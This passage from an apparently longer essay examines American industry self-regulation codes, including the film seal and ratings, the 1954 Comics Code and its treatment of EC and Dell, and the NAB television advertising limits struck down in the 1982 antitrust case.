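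Once the studios had lost their theaters, the chains could ignore the seal, and other changes helped make them willing to take that risk. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects films, in a case brought by Joseph Burstyn, the distributor who had also fought Breen over *The Bicycle Thief*. Television was also drawing audiences away. Weekly attendance fell from 90 million in 1946 to 40 million in 1960, so theaters needed films that could attract a crowd.

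Although the market was shrinking, the number of independent producers rose from 40 in 1945 to 165 in 1955, according to *Crise du dispositif*. One would expect such a rise if the studios had been keeping independents out. But the antitrust case ended other restrictive practices at the same time, so the figures cannot show how much the seal contributed to any exclusion.

### Whom the code restrained

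Koppes argues that the code's main purpose was to discipline the studios themselves. During the Depression, each studio could fill seats with films about sex and crime, but those films together risked a boycott or a federal law. He compares this to a cartel whose members are tempted to cut prices. Breen's office stopped any one studio from gaining an advantage by making a forbidden film.

The code restricted the major studios' own films. In 1934 Paramount had to rework and retitle the Mae West film *It Ain't No Sin*. MGM had to abandon a plan to film *The Postman Always Rings Twice*. After the success of *The Moon Is Blue*, some major studios set up subsidiaries to distribute films without going through Joseph Breen's office, which enforced the code. This suggests that the code had been costing them money.

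Some outsiders had little trouble getting a seal. Shortly after the war, the association gave seals to Roberto Rossellini's *Open City* and *Paisan* and to De Sica's *Shoeshine*, although *Open City* included drug dealing, torture and a lesbian relationship. The association's New York office handled foreign films and judged them by how a small audience of enthusiasts would react. These approvals make it harder to argue that Breen's staff had a policy of using the seal against foreign competitors, though films for small audiences also posed little threat to the studios.

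The Code could both restrain the studios and shut out independents. A code that bound only the studios would have helped their competitors, so the studios could afford to give up profitable subjects only if their theaters also refused films on those subjects from everyone else.

A stronger objection is that independents would have struggled anyway. Under the studios' block booking, a theater had to take a package of films, including some not yet made, to get the ones it wanted. Three or four such packages could nearly fill its schedule. The studios also kept their stars under seven-year contracts, and most independents relied on the studios for distribution. An independent film with a seal could still fail to find a good theater, so the seal requirement may have added little to already severe obstacles.

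This objection assumes that block booking would have survived without the code. Maltby argues that the association repeatedly used disputes about morals to distract from its members' business practices. In 1934 Breen, who was secretly helping to plan the Catholic campaign, wanted the bishops to keep their demands about the code separate from any attack on block booking. Two years later the association gave legislators bound volumes of Breen's decisions to lobby against bills to ban block booking. The Senate passed such a bill in 1938 and again in 1940, but the House never voted on it.

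If Maltby is right, the code may have hurt independents most by helping to preserve the studios' other advantages. Block booking and theater ownership affected every independent film, while the seal affected only the few that Breen refused or changed. Nobody can say whether Congress would have acted without the code, since the association also lobbied effectively. The code did not protect the studios indefinitely, because the Supreme Court ended block booking.

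### Ratings and the X

In November 1968 the association, by then the Motion Picture Association of America, replaced the seal with age ratings. Preminger had campaigned for an adults-only label since *The Moon Is Blue*. Producers no longer had to remove adult material to get the association's approval, because they could accept an X, which barred children. Companies outside the association could also release a film without a rating.

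The association had not registered X as a trademark, so any distributor could put the label on its own films, and pornographers began doing so. Many theaters then refused to show X-rated films, and many newspapers refused to advertise them. Independent distributors complained that the rating now hurt serious films about sex commercially, and that the association's raters were more lenient with the major studios.

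Miramax, then an independent distributor, took the complaint to a New York state court in 1990, after the association gave an X to Pedro Almodóvar's *Tie Me Up! Tie Me Down!* Miramax asked the court to overturn the rating as arbitrary, so the case did not test the system under antitrust law. Judge Charles Ramos let the rating stand, but he described the system as a form of censorship and criticized the association for deciding what was suitable for children without professional guidance.

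Miramax released the film unrated. That September the association replaced X with NC-17 and registered the new label as a trademark, so that pornographers could not use it. Many theaters and newspapers then treated NC-17 films much as they had treated X-rated films.

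## Comics: the 1954 code and the publishers who left the market

In 1954, a year after Otto Preminger released *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal, American comic book publishers adopted a seal of their own. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) reports that the number of titles had risen from about 300 in 1950 to more than 650 in 1953, and that crime and horror comics made up roughly a fifth of the output. Moore's *Illustrated, Incitive, and Indecent* cites Shawna Kidman's estimate of around 70 million readers.

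Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, argued that crime and horror comics taught children violence, and a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings in New York on April 21 and 22 and June 4, 1954. *The Fifth Horseman*, a history of the federal investigations, recounts the testimony of William Gaines, whose company, EC, was known for its horror comics. Gaines said his only limit was good taste. Senator Estes Kefauver then showed him an EC cover with a man holding a bloody ax and a woman's severed head. Gaines said it was in good taste for a horror comic. The exchange made the front page of the New York Times, according to Amy Kiste Nyberg's history of the comics code.

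### The association and its holdouts

Publishers had tried a code before, in 1948, when twelve of them, who produced about a third of all comics, formed an association with six rules and a seal. Some members soon resigned because they did not want to be associated with publishers they considered inferior. By 1950 the association had stopped reviewing comics, but the remaining members kept printing the seal.

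Gaines called the meeting that led to the second attempt. According to *"Operation Clean-Up" and After*, he proposed a group that would study whether comics caused delinquency, handle publicity and head off legislation. The nine publishers who came voted instead to ban the words "crime," "horror" and "terror" from titles. The ban would have eliminated his best sellers, and he walked out.

On September 7, 1954, seventeen publishers announced the Comics Magazine Association of America, with John Goldwater of Archie Comics as its president. They claimed to represent 90 percent of the industry's output. This cannot have been right, because Dell stayed out and published about a third of all comics.

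By December, 28 of 31 publishers had joined. The three holdouts were Dell, Gilberton and EC. Dell, which published Bugs Bunny, Lone Ranger and Disney comics, did not want to vouch for companies whose work it thought less worthy. Gilberton, which published *Classics Illustrated*, denied that its adaptations of famous books were comics at all.

The association hired a New York magistrate, Charles Murphy, to run its review office, the Comics Code Authority. Murphy took the job on the condition that members cancel their horror comics, and they dropped 35 titles before the code took effect. The association adopted the code on October 26.

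The code imposed costs on its own members. Murphy and five reviewers checked every story before it went to print. By late December they had reviewed 400 issues, rejected 126 stories and made publishers replace 5,656 panels, an average of 14 an issue. Many changes had nothing to do with crime or horror. Hastings (2022), in *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954*, quotes Murphy as saying that a quarter of the drawings needed changes to play down "feminine curves."

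### Which publishers the clauses hit

Two of the code's clauses affected horror comics most. The first, as reproduced in History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*, read "No comic magazine shall use the word horror or terror in its title." The second banned scenes involving "walking dead, torture, vampires and vampirism, ghouls, cannibalism, and werewolfism."

The code restricted publishers of crime comics less severely. They could keep the word "crime" in a title if they used it with restraint, never alone on a cover and never in letters much larger than the title's other words. Their stories had to show good triumphing "in every instance" and the criminal being punished.

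These rules affected much of EC's list. Of the nine titles it published in the spring of 1954, three were horror comics and two more were crime and suspense comics. In one story from *The Haunt of Fear* that the senators discussed, an orphan discovers that his foster parents are vampires, turns into a werewolf and eats them. In another EC story, a young girl shoots her father and frames her mother. The mother dies in the electric chair, and the girl happily goes to live with her aunt. The code ruled out the first story for its monsters and the second for its ending.

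The Senate committee printed every publisher's list, which makes it possible to compare EC with its competitors.

| Publisher | Titles, spring 1954 | With "horror" or "terror" in the title | Examples of other crime or supernatural titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | 107 | 0 | None |
| Atlas (later Marvel) | 64 | 0 | *Strange Tales*, *Journey into Mystery* |
| St. John | 55 | 2 | *Nightmare*, *Crime on the Run* |
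| National (DC) | 40 | 0 | *House of Mystery* |
| Harvey | 26 | 1 | *Witches Tales*, *Chamber of Chills* |
| Star | 19 | 3 | *Ghostly Weird Stories* |
| Archie | 15 | 0 | None |
| EC | 9 | 1 | *Tales from the Crypt*, *Crime SuspenStories* |

Across the industry, eleven comics had one of the two banned words in the title, and only one of them, *The Vault of Horror*, belonged to EC. The clauses did not affect Archie and barely affected National. But Atlas and Harvey, both larger than EC, had to change or cancel supernatural comics of their own.

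A catch-all clause also prohibited anything "contrary to the spirit and intent of the code" that offended good taste. This gave Murphy wide discretion to reject comics that obeyed every listed rule.

### Wholesalers as gatekeepers

Publishers could not easily bypass the companies that carried comics to newsstands. Thirteen national distributors decided how many copies of each issue to send to each wholesaler. About 950 independent wholesalers, along with 400 branches of the largest distributor, American News, made up mixed bundles of magazines for about 100,000 newsdealers. The dealers often had little say in what the bundles contained.

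Nyberg writes that the wholesalers enforced the code by agreeing to handle only comics with the seal. They made exceptions for Dell and *Classics Illustrated*.

Wholesalers could ruin a publisher even if only some of them refused its comics. The usual minimum printing was 300,000 copies, and the average publisher had to sell about 65 percent of them, or 195,000, to break even. If the copies were spread evenly across newsstands and wholesalers serving 40 percent of the newsstands refused an issue, only 180,000 copies would go on sale. The publisher would lose money even if every copy sold.

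Goldwater said in 1955 that distributors would not refuse comics that lacked the seal, because doing so might be illegal. Several distributors belonged to his association, so a refusal could have looked like a joint boycott. But when Gaines appealed to distributors for support, they would not carry EC's comics without the seal.

Months before the seal existed, political pressure had led distributors to start controlling what publishers released. In June 1954 an executive of American News testified that the company ordered publishers to cancel titles that drew official complaints. Independent News, a subsidiary of National, also distributed comics for several of National's competitors. After the April hearings it told some of them to cancel comics or tone them down.

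### EC joins and then leaves

Gaines gave up horror comics before the code could ban them. On September 14, 1954, a week after the association's debut, he announced that he was canceling his crime and horror comics at a cost of $250,000 a year. He said that parents seemed to want this, and that he would join the association only if its code eliminated crime and horror comics. *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* instead attributes the decision to his need to placate distributors, who were refusing his comics.

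Gaines's new comics still needed a seal. Near the end of 1954 he agreed to join the association that issued it, explaining that he had to choose between "this censorship body" and closing his offices. The trade shunned EC's comics even when they carried the seal, and Gaines fought with Murphy for ten months.

Nyberg found at least three versions of the best-known dispute between Gaines and Murphy, none of which involves the code's horror clauses. Gaines said that Murphy rejected a story showing a black astronaut with sweat on his face, saying that the code forbade ridicule of any race or religion, and backed down when Gaines threatened to sue. In another version, Murphy never approved the story and Gaines printed it with the seal anyway. EC's business manager said that Murphy objected to the story's robots because he believed that only humans had been granted the ability to think.

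Gaines resigned from the association on October 25, 1955, and stopped publishing comic books. He kept publishing *Mad*, a satirical comic he had turned into a magazine that summer. Histories of *Mad* usually attribute the change to its editor, Harvey Kurtzman, who wanted to run a magazine, but the new format also put *Mad* outside Murphy's authority.

EC's failure is weaker evidence against the seal than it first appears, because wholesalers seem to have judged EC and Dell by their reputations. Gaines could not get his comics sold even with the seal, while Dell refused it and remained the industry's leading publisher. The seal probably mattered more to publishers that were neither notorious nor famous for wholesome comics.

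### Whether larger publishers were targeting their rivals

The charge that competitors used the code against EC goes back to Gaines. R.C. Harvey reports in *John Goldwater, the Comics Code Authority, and Archie* that Gaines suggested more than once that Goldwater's main motive was to put EC out of business. Goldwater was one of the code's principal authors and led the association for 25 years. Strict rules would also cost his own company nothing, since none of Archie's fifteen titles was a crime or horror comic.

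Gaines was hardly neutral, however. In his essay *The Other Guys*, the writer and comics collector Lawrence Watt-Evans denies that anyone designed the code to kill EC. He argues that the story spread because EC's fans wrote the histories of horror comics and took Gaines's word for what happened.

The senators' evidence supports Watt-Evans's point that EC was not the only target. Of the seven stories that their report summarized as typical, three came from Story Comics, two from EC, and one each from Ace and Atlas. The ban also had a source other than Goldwater, since Murphy insisted on canceling horror comics. But the publishers at Gaines's meeting had voted for something similar before they hired Murphy.

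EC was too small for its competitors to gain much from its removal. Gaines said he was giving up $250,000 a year, while the industry's revenue was about $90 million. The committee estimated that crime and horror comics as a whole brought in $18 million a year, so Archie and National could have gained more if readers of those comics had switched to theirs. But sales fell across the industry after 1954, so any switching did not make up for the readers who left.

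Dell's refusal to join is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that the code was a cartel. Dell sold 435 million comics in 1953, 40 million more than the year before, and the code did not restrain it. Goldwater praised its comics as wholesome but accused it of "shirking its public responsibility" by staying out. A cartel can't do much to raise prices or limit output when its largest competitor is free to ignore it.

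Dell stayed out of the code, and its publisher, George Delacorte, complained that people took the missing seal to mean that Dell's comics were bad. In March 1955, when the first comics with the seal appeared, Dell began printing a "Pledge to Parents" that its trademark guaranteed clean entertainment. Dell was well enough known to vouch for its own comics, but a small publisher with equally harmless comics might not have been. The code could therefore have protected middle-sized publishers from smaller ones even though it did not bind Dell, the market leader.

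The association also resisted a law that copied parts of its code, which is evidence against the view that it planned to burden rivals. Murphy had refused to endorse writing the code into law, and when New York's legislature took up the bill in 1955, Goldwater asked lawmakers to wait. The state enacted it anyway. Anyone who published a comic with "crime," "sex," "horror" or "terror" in the title faced a fine of $500, a year in prison or both. However, the law was stricter than the code about the word "crime," so members that published crime comics had their own reason to oppose it. About a dozen states had restricted comics by July 1955.

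The seal was also a poor guide for parents. In 1956 a citizens' committee in Cincinnati rated 268 comics and found something objectionable in 105 of the 203 that carried the seal, but in only 10 of the 65 that did not. The code may still have affected its members' comics, since the share of all comics that the committee found unobjectionable rose from 37 percent in 1955 to 57 percent in 1956.

### What the senators concluded

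In its March 1955 report, the Senate Judiciary Committee "flatly" rejected government censorship as incompatible with a free press and called the new association a step in the right direction. But it warned that if self-regulation failed, the country would find other ways to protect children.

The committee also advised the industry that, for a code to work, publishers had to persuade the public to buy only comics with the seal, and nearly all publishers had to take part. If respectable publishers stayed out, an unscrupulous one could leave off the seal and hide among them. The senators were therefore recommending pressure on outsiders, among other things, and a publisher could support it without planning to harm competitors.

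The committee also looked into tie-in sales. Some newsdealers had testified that wholesalers withheld popular magazines from dealers who refused crime and horror comics, which distributors denied. The committee thought no new federal law was necessary at that time and referred the matter to the Attorney General to determine whether tie-in sales, if proven, violated existing antitrust laws. If the dealers were right, wholesalers had used their control of the newsstands to force horror comics on dealers before using it to keep such comics out.

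### What else shrank the market

Comics sales collapsed within two years of the hearings. The available counts come from different sources and do not fit together well.

| Date | Titles | Copies sold a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | About 270 | 50 million | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 1953 | More than 650 | 68 million | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 1953 peak | | 90 million | *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* |
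| July 1954 | 364 | | *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* |
| July 1955 | | 50 million | *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* |
| End of 1955 | | 40 million | *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* |
| May 1956 | 293 | | *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* |

The Senate committee's full list for the spring of 1954 had 676 titles, nearly twice the count for July 1954, partly because the committee counted 93 issues of *Classics Illustrated* as separate titles. The code therefore does not explain the whole difference between the committee's 676 titles and the 293 titles of 1956.

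In the second set of figures, the number of titles fell by a fifth between July 1954 and May 1956. Monthly sales fell by more than half from their 1953 peak. Crime and horror comics had been about a fifth of the output, so losing all of them would explain less than half of the drop in sales. If the committee's lower figure for 1953 is right, sales fell by about 40 percent, and crime and horror comics could account for half of the drop. On either estimate, readers were also buying fewer of the comics that the code allowed. The trade paper Printers' Ink blamed the campaign against horror comics, which may have put parents off comics in general.

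The number of publishers is even harder to establish. The Senate committee reported 34 in 1948. In 1954 it found 112 companies, but many had the same owners, and it sorted them into about 40 groups in a chart. The association's total that December was 31. Different definitions may explain some of the decline from 40 to 31. Any publishers that did leave in that period were gone before the first comics with the seal reached newsstands in March 1955. Nyberg writes that several companies besides EC closed in the 1950s partly because of the code, and that by the late 1970s only four publishers were active in the association.

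Oversupply was hurting publishers well before the hearings. About 500 titles were on the market by September 1952, and at the end of that year Hillman Periodicals dropped all its comics and detective magazines, blaming the glut. Hillman had been selling 58 to 60 percent of its comics, which was thought to be better than the national average, but the typical publisher needed to sell 65 percent. In early 1953, EC told its readers that the industry was full of rumors of publishers closing.

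Nyberg includes television, which was also competing for children's attention, among the causes of the decline. Television does not easily explain the timing, because comics sales kept growing until 1953 while television spread. It may better explain why sales did not recover.

The collapse of American News in 1957 came too late to explain the losses of 1954 and 1955, but it hurt publishers that had survived them. The company had distributed 287 of the 676 titles on the Senate committee's list. Martin Goodman, who owned Atlas, had recently closed his own distribution company and moved his comics to American News. When American News gave up distributing magazines, he had to turn to Independent News, which belonged to his competitor National.

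Independent News accepted Goodman's comics but limited him, by most accounts, to eight a month. At that rate he could publish sixteen titles if each came out every other month, a quarter of the 64 he had in 1954. The cap lasted about a decade, by which time his company had become Marvel. Independent News may have wanted to avoid flooding a weak market, but its owner, National, also benefited from having less competition. National could limit Goodman's output without the code because it owned his distributor.

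### Getting round the newsstand

Publishers who wanted to avoid the code had to find other places to sell. From the late 1960s, underground cartoonists sold comics for adults without the code's seal, often in shops that also sold drug paraphernalia. These shops didn't depend on the magazine wholesalers, so Murphy's successors had no power over what the shops stocked.

Established publishers still relied on newsstands. In 1971 Marvel released a Spider-Man story about drug abuse without the seal, after the association refused permission. The association reprimanded Marvel, which promised to publish no more comics without approval. But Marvel's request had prompted the association to revise the code. The new version relaxed the rules on crime and allowed horror comics again, but still banned the words "horror" and "terror" from their titles.

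Specialist shops did more to weaken the seal. In 1972 the convention organizer Phil Seuling began buying comics directly from publishers for the few shops that specialized in them. The shops could not return unsold copies, so publishers took less risk and gave them larger discounts. Sales to these shops grew from 6 percent of Marvel's gross sales in 1979 to 50 percent in 1985, according to figures the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib. New publishers could now enter the market without a seal, and some sold comics for adults.

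Caplan suggests that shops were slow to serve readers whom the newsstands would not because the main customers were children, who depended on disapproving parents for money and transportation. Specialist shops became viable once there were enough adult collectors. If Caplan is right, parents' disapproval was a major reason that comics refused by newsstands stayed off the market, and publishers who broke with the association in the 1950s would have had trouble finding customers even with shops of their own. Marvel left the code in 2001, and DC and Archie dropped the seal in 2011.

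## Broadcasting: advertising limits and the 1982 antitrust case

American television stations had a seal too, but they could broadcast without it. They needed a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigned a limited number of channels and expected license holders to serve the public interest. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the trade association of the stations and networks, therefore could not keep a new station off the air the way wholesalers kept comics off newsstands. But its code could limit how much advertising time stations sold, and in 1979 the federal government sued to end those limits.

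### Pressure from Congress and the FCC

In 1951 Senator William Benton of Connecticut proposed a citizens' board to review radio and television programs and report to Congress. The NAB adopted its television code that December, and it took effect in March 1952. Any station could subscribe, whether or not it belonged to the association, and subscribers could display a Seal of Good Practice. The code set standards for programs as well as advertising.

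In 1963 the FCC proposed turning the code's limits on advertising time into binding rules. Broadcasters opposed the plan, even though the limits came from their own code. The House of Representatives held hearings on bills to forbid such rules and passed one in February 1964, but the FCC had already dropped the plan. It considered the code effective enough to make rules unnecessary, according to the federal judge Harold Greene (1982) in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*. During the dispute, the NAB told the FCC that restrictions on advertising affect its price, and government lawyers later used that statement against the code.

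The broadcasters' resistance to FCC rules counts slightly against the theory that they were running a cartel. A cartel would normally welcome rules that also bound stations outside the code, which were free to sell extra time while subscribers held back. But even a cartel might have preferred its own code, because broadcasters could relax it whenever they liked and a station that broke it risked only its seal, not its license.

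The FCC's influence was more obvious in 1975. Congressional committees had pressed the agency to act on sex and violence on television, and its chairman, Richard Wiley, had raised the matter with the heads of the networks. The NAB then added a "family viewing" policy to its code. According to *It's All In the Family*, the policy kept unsuitable entertainment programs out of the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it. Programs shown later had to carry a warning if many viewers might find them disturbing.

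The Writers Guild of America, West, and Tandem Productions, which made the comedy *All in the Family*, challenged the policy in court. In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976), Judge Warren Ferguson of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held that the FCC had violated the First Amendment by pressuring broadcasters to adopt the policy. An appeals court overturned his decision in 1979 on other grounds, mainly that the writers should have taken their complaint to the FCC first.

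For producers, the family viewing policy resembled the film seal more than the advertising limits did. Three networks bought most of the country's new entertainment programs, so a producer whose comedy they thought too adult for eight o'clock had few other buyers for that hour. But the producer could still sell the program for a later hour, and the policy restricted established producers, including Tandem, one of the most successful in television, as much as new ones. The policy is better evidence that a regulator can use a private code to obtain what it might not be allowed to order directly.

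### What the code limited

The government's case concerned advertising, which the code restricted in three ways. The simplest was a cap on the minutes per hour that a station could give to commercials and to promotions for its own programs. The table shows the caps in the code's 1981 edition, which is attached to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982).

| Type of station or program | Maximum minutes per hour |
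|---|---|
| Network affiliates, prime time | 9.5, plus 0.5 for promotions |
| Network affiliates, other times | 16 |
| Independent stations, prime time | 14 |
| Independent stations, other times | 16 |
| Children's programs, weekends | 9.5 |
| Children's programs, weekdays | 12 |

The code also limited interruptions. In prime time, a network affiliate could interrupt an hour-long program up to four times, with no more than four commercials in a row. It could show up to three announcements in the station break between programs.

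Together these rules discouraged short commercials, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) explains. Four interruptions with four commercials each, plus a station break with three, make 19 commercials an hour. At 30 seconds each, they fill nine and a half minutes, the most the code allowed. At 15 seconds each, the station would reach the limit on the number of commercials with half its advertising time unsold. Stations therefore had little reason to sell commercials shorter than 30 seconds.

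The last of the three was the two-product rule, which barred commercials shorter than 60 seconds from advertising two or more products. The NAB made an exception for related products if the commercial used the same voices and setting throughout, so that viewers would take it for a single message. It also exempted shops and service businesses, so a department store could show several products in a 30-second commercial, while a manufacturer could not show two unrelated ones.

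### How the two-product rule raised costs

Suppose a small company advertises its shampoo in 30-second commercials that cost $50,000 each. It wants to introduce a shaving cream and expects that mentioning it during the last ten seconds of each commercial would bring in $20,000 per airing without hurting shampoo sales. If no rule prevents this, the mention costs nothing extra and the company gains the full $20,000.

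Under the rule, the company has to buy a full minute for $100,000 or a separate 30-second commercial for the shaving cream. Either choice costs another $50,000. The extra time might sell more shaving cream, but unless it brings in at least $50,000, the company will keep the new product off television. If the company has $500,000 to spend and advertises both products, each appears in five time slots instead of ten.

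A large competitor that already buys 60-second commercials for its own shampoo can advertise a shaving cream in them at no extra charge. The rule applies to both companies but raises costs only for the one that buys less time. Real sums could be larger than these, since Greene put the price difference between 30 and 60 seconds on a highly rated network program at well over $100,000.

In 1964, the NAB considered banning all commercials for more than one product, which the trade called "piggybacks." The chief counsel of Helene Curtis Industries, a hair products maker, said a ban would penalize small television advertisers. The president of Alberto-Culver, another hair products maker, predicted that it would drive many of them out of television. He added that a company could use a profitable product to cover much of the cost of introducing a new one, and that newspapers and magazines had no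 such rule. The NAB then adopted the two-product rule instead of a complete ban.

Both companies were arguing for their own interests and predicting what would happen rather than reporting what had. Greene cited no count of the companies or products that the rule kept off television. But the added cost follows from the rule itself, however many companies it affected.

### The lawsuit

In *United States of America v. National Association of Broadcasters*, filed on June 14, 1979, the U.S. Department of Justice accused the association of conspiring with its members to restrict the supply of advertising time and suppress price competition. Commercial stations took in more than $3.6 billion from advertisers in 1977, and the networks more than $3.2 billion. In the 50 largest television markets, over 93 percent of the networks' affiliates subscribed to the code.

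The complaint focused on the limits on advertising minutes and interruptions. It did not name the two-product rule, although that was the only rule Greene later condemned without a trial.

The NAB argued that its code was voluntary. Greene replied that subscribers had promised to follow it and that the NAB checked whether they did. Its Code Authority had an annual budget of about $770,000 and examined stations' program logs for one or two five-day periods each year. A station that persistently broke the rules could lose the seal. The penalty was mild, but a Code Authority official had testified that the threat helped get stations to comply, because they did not want a reputation for resisting a good system.

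Advertisers faced stronger pressure. The NAB had told the Federal Trade Commission that national advertisers needed to make sure their commercials complied with the code "to gain access to the networks." The networks could therefore turn away advertisers, who were their customers, whereas the film studios' theaters had been able to turn away rival producers.

The NAB also cited the 1946 ruling against Howard Hughes over *The Outlaw*. Greene found it unhelpful because that case was about whether the film companies had organized a boycott, not whether a trade code counts as an agreement under the Sherman Act.

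### Greene's decision of March 1982

On March 3, 1982, Greene held that the two-product rule was illegal per se. Pitofsky later noted this as the exception to the usual treatment of industry codes. Greene compared the rule with an earlier case in which macaroni makers had agreed on a formula for their products to reduce demand for durum wheat and so lower the price they paid for it. The broadcasters had instead increased demand for what they sold, by making advertisers buy more time than they wanted. He also compared the rule to tying, in which a seller with market power makes customers buy something they don't want in order to get something they do.

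Greene thought a single station might be allowed to set a minimum purchase, because advertisers could go to another station, but the agreement removed that alternative.

The Justice Department also wanted Greene to condemn the limits on advertising minutes per se, as an output restriction. He refused because television was an unusual market. Channels were scarce, broadcast time was limited, and the FCC already expected stations to avoid excessive advertising. Stations might have sold no more advertising time without the code, in which case the code had not reduced supply.

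Greene left this question for a trial under the rule of reason, but indicated that the limits would be illegal if they had more than a trivial effect on the price of advertising time. The NAB's lawyer had already conceded some effect, while arguing that "everything has an impact on price." As possible evidence, Greene suggested that the government could show that stations outside the code charged less for the same amount of time, or the NAB could show that they ran just as many commercials as subscribers did.

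The limits on interruptions also needed a trial. A standard format might help advertisers compare prices or help stations coordinate them, and neither side had given Greene much evidence about its economic effects.

The evidence about motives was mixed. NAB officials swore they had only wanted to spare viewers too many commercials, and one said advertising rates had never been a consideration. But in memos from June 1963, the code's staff discussed which changes would bring in more money. One memo recommended a reduction in prime time that offered "obvious revenue opportunities for all." Greene also left the question of the association's purpose for trial, although the government could win by proving harmful effects alone.

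### Whether the FCC's approval protected the code

The NAB argued that the government had endorsed its code. Two congressional committees may have supported self-regulation in the 1960s, and a Justice Department official had written at the time that the association's goals appeared commendable. Greene held that this general praise did not cover the specific advertising rules. Only Congress could exempt an industry from the antitrust laws, and it had not exempted television advertising.

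The FCC had been more specific about the limits on advertising minutes. When it renewed some stations' licenses, it noted with approval that they had complied. In 1974 it said that the code's limits for children's programs were comparable to those it would have considered imposing itself. In October 1979, four months after the lawsuit began, FCC chairman Charles Ferris told Congress that the agency had been willing to accept possible price increases in return for other public benefits. But he said that it had never reviewed the code under antitrust law and that doing so was the Justice Department's job.

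Greene told both sides to present evidence and arguments at trial about whether the FCC's approval mattered legally. The case never went to trial, so it did not settle how far a regulator's encouragement can help defend an industry code.

### Whether the limits served viewers

The broadcasters' main defense was that the limits protected the public. Without the code, they argued, television would fill up with advertising or the FCC would have to regulate commercials. The Justice Department answered that stations had to compete for viewers, who could turn to cable and videotape if commercials became too annoying.

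Greene did not decide who was right. In its 1978 ruling on the engineers' code of ethics, the Supreme Court had held that an industry cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself harms the public. That principle could also affect agreements among AI developers to slow down.

The viewers' interest was a fairly weak defense of the two-product rule. Greene pointed out that two products in 30 seconds create no more clutter than four in 60 seconds, which the code allowed. But he overlooked or did not have the 1981 edition's rule that a minute-long commercial for unrelated products counted as two or more announcements toward the limit on consecutive ones. This helps the NAB a little, because it means the NAB was also trying to limit clutter in longer commercials, though less strictly.

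The limits on minutes are harder to judge, because fewer commercials are a real benefit to viewers. An economist at the Federal Trade Commission, Beales (1980), in *Television Program Quality and Restrictions on the Number of Commercials*, examined them by treating the NAB as the manager of a cartel. He pointed out that advertisers pay to reach viewers, so a station's real output is the number of commercials multiplied by the audience for each. In his model, a station's profit is

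P × n × A(Q, n) − C(Q),

where *P* is the price of showing one commercial to one viewer, *n* is the number of commercials, *A* is the audience, *Q* is the quality of the program and *C* is what that quality costs. The audience grows with better programs and shrinks with more commercials.

For example, suppose a program without commercials would attract 2 million viewers and every one-minute commercial drives away 100,000. Ten commercials would leave 1 million viewers and produce 10 million viewings of commercials. An eleventh would reduce the total to 9.9 million, so a station would stop at ten even without a code. If a code allowed only eight, the audience would rise to 1.2 million and the total would fall to 9.6 million. The station would show 20 percent fewer commercials, but advertisers would lose only 4 percent of the viewings.

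In this model, competing stations already take account of viewers' dislike of commercials, but they spend more on programs than a cartel would want. The NAB could hardly measure and police program quality, but it could count commercials. A station limited to fewer commercials might earn less from each additional viewer and so spend less on attracting one. As a result, viewers could end up with fewer interruptions but worse programs.

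The result depends on how advertisers respond to higher prices. Beales cited research suggesting that a 1 percent increase in the price of network advertising reduced the amount bought by about 1 percent. Stations would then take in the same revenue however much they restricted advertising, and the limits could raise their profits only by reducing their spending on programs. On this evidence, Beales concluded that either removing or tightening the limits would improve programs.

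Beales assumed that the NAB chose the limits to maximize the industry's profits, and he ignored competition among stations for viewers. His paper therefore shows only that the broadcasters' defense may be wrong. He did not measure what happened to programs.

### The settlement of November 1982

The NAB appealed Greene's March decision but settled with the government in July. Greene approved the settlement on November 23 (*United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters*, 1982). The association had to cancel all three kinds of limit and could not adopt new ones for ten years. Each station could still set its own limits, and broadcasters could still lobby together for a law or an FCC rule.

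The NAB did not admit breaking the law. The Justice Department also agreed not to oppose a request to the appeals court to cancel the March decision. Canceling it would make it harder for advertisers to use the decision in suits for damages. No advertiser objected during the 60-day comment period, perhaps because few had lost enough to consider suing.

The objection came from Action for Children's Television, a campaign group that wanted to keep the limits on advertising to children. Greene sympathized but held that stations could not jointly restrict supply, even for a worthy purpose. He suggested that the group press stations individually or go to the FCC. In 1990 Congress passed a law limiting advertising in children's programs to 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays. The weekday limit was the same as the old code's, and the weekend limit was one minute higher.

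### Who bore the cost

Greene noted that no competitor claimed the code had shut it out. The alleged victims were the stations' customers, both advertisers and viewers.

Stations outside the code probably gained from it. In 1978 more than 65 percent of commercial stations subscribed, and they accounted for about 85 percent of viewing, so the average station outside had about a third of the average subscriber's audience. If the code raised the price of advertising, these smaller stations could charge more without limiting how much they sold. The NAB acknowledged that some of them followed the code anyway, so not all took full advantage.

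The code was also more lenient toward independent stations, which usually had smaller audiences than the networks' affiliates. In prime time it allowed them 14 minutes of commercials an hour, nearly 50 percent more than affiliates. Subscribers who wanted to hold back the independents probably would not have written such a rule. However, the limits on consecutive commercials made some unusual formats impractical. An independent station that interrupted an hour-long program only once could show at most seven commercials in that break, so each would have to last two minutes to fill the 14 minutes allowed. The code could therefore prevent a smaller station from attracting viewers with long stretches of uninterrupted programming.

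FCC licensing limited the number of stations far more than the code did. It also made a limit on advertising easier to sustain, because a new station attracted by higher prices could not sell advertising until the FCC gave it a channel. The code's subscribers benefited from this barrier to entry, though the code did not create it.

Any barrier the code itself created was in the markets for advertised products. A small company with a new shaving cream had to pay for extra time that its larger competitor already owned. In his November decision, Greene wrote that the two-product rule had unfairly favored companies with bigger advertising budgets. But those companies had not written the rule. Broadcasters gained by selling more time, and had no obvious reason to care who sold the most shaving cream.

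### Advertising after the code

The NAB abandoned the whole television code after the case, including the program standards that the government had not challenged. In the mid-1980s the networks began selling 15-second commercials, which quickly became common. This fits the Justice Department's explanation that the code had effectively set a minimum of 30 seconds, although rising airtime prices also gave advertisers a reason to want shorter commercials.

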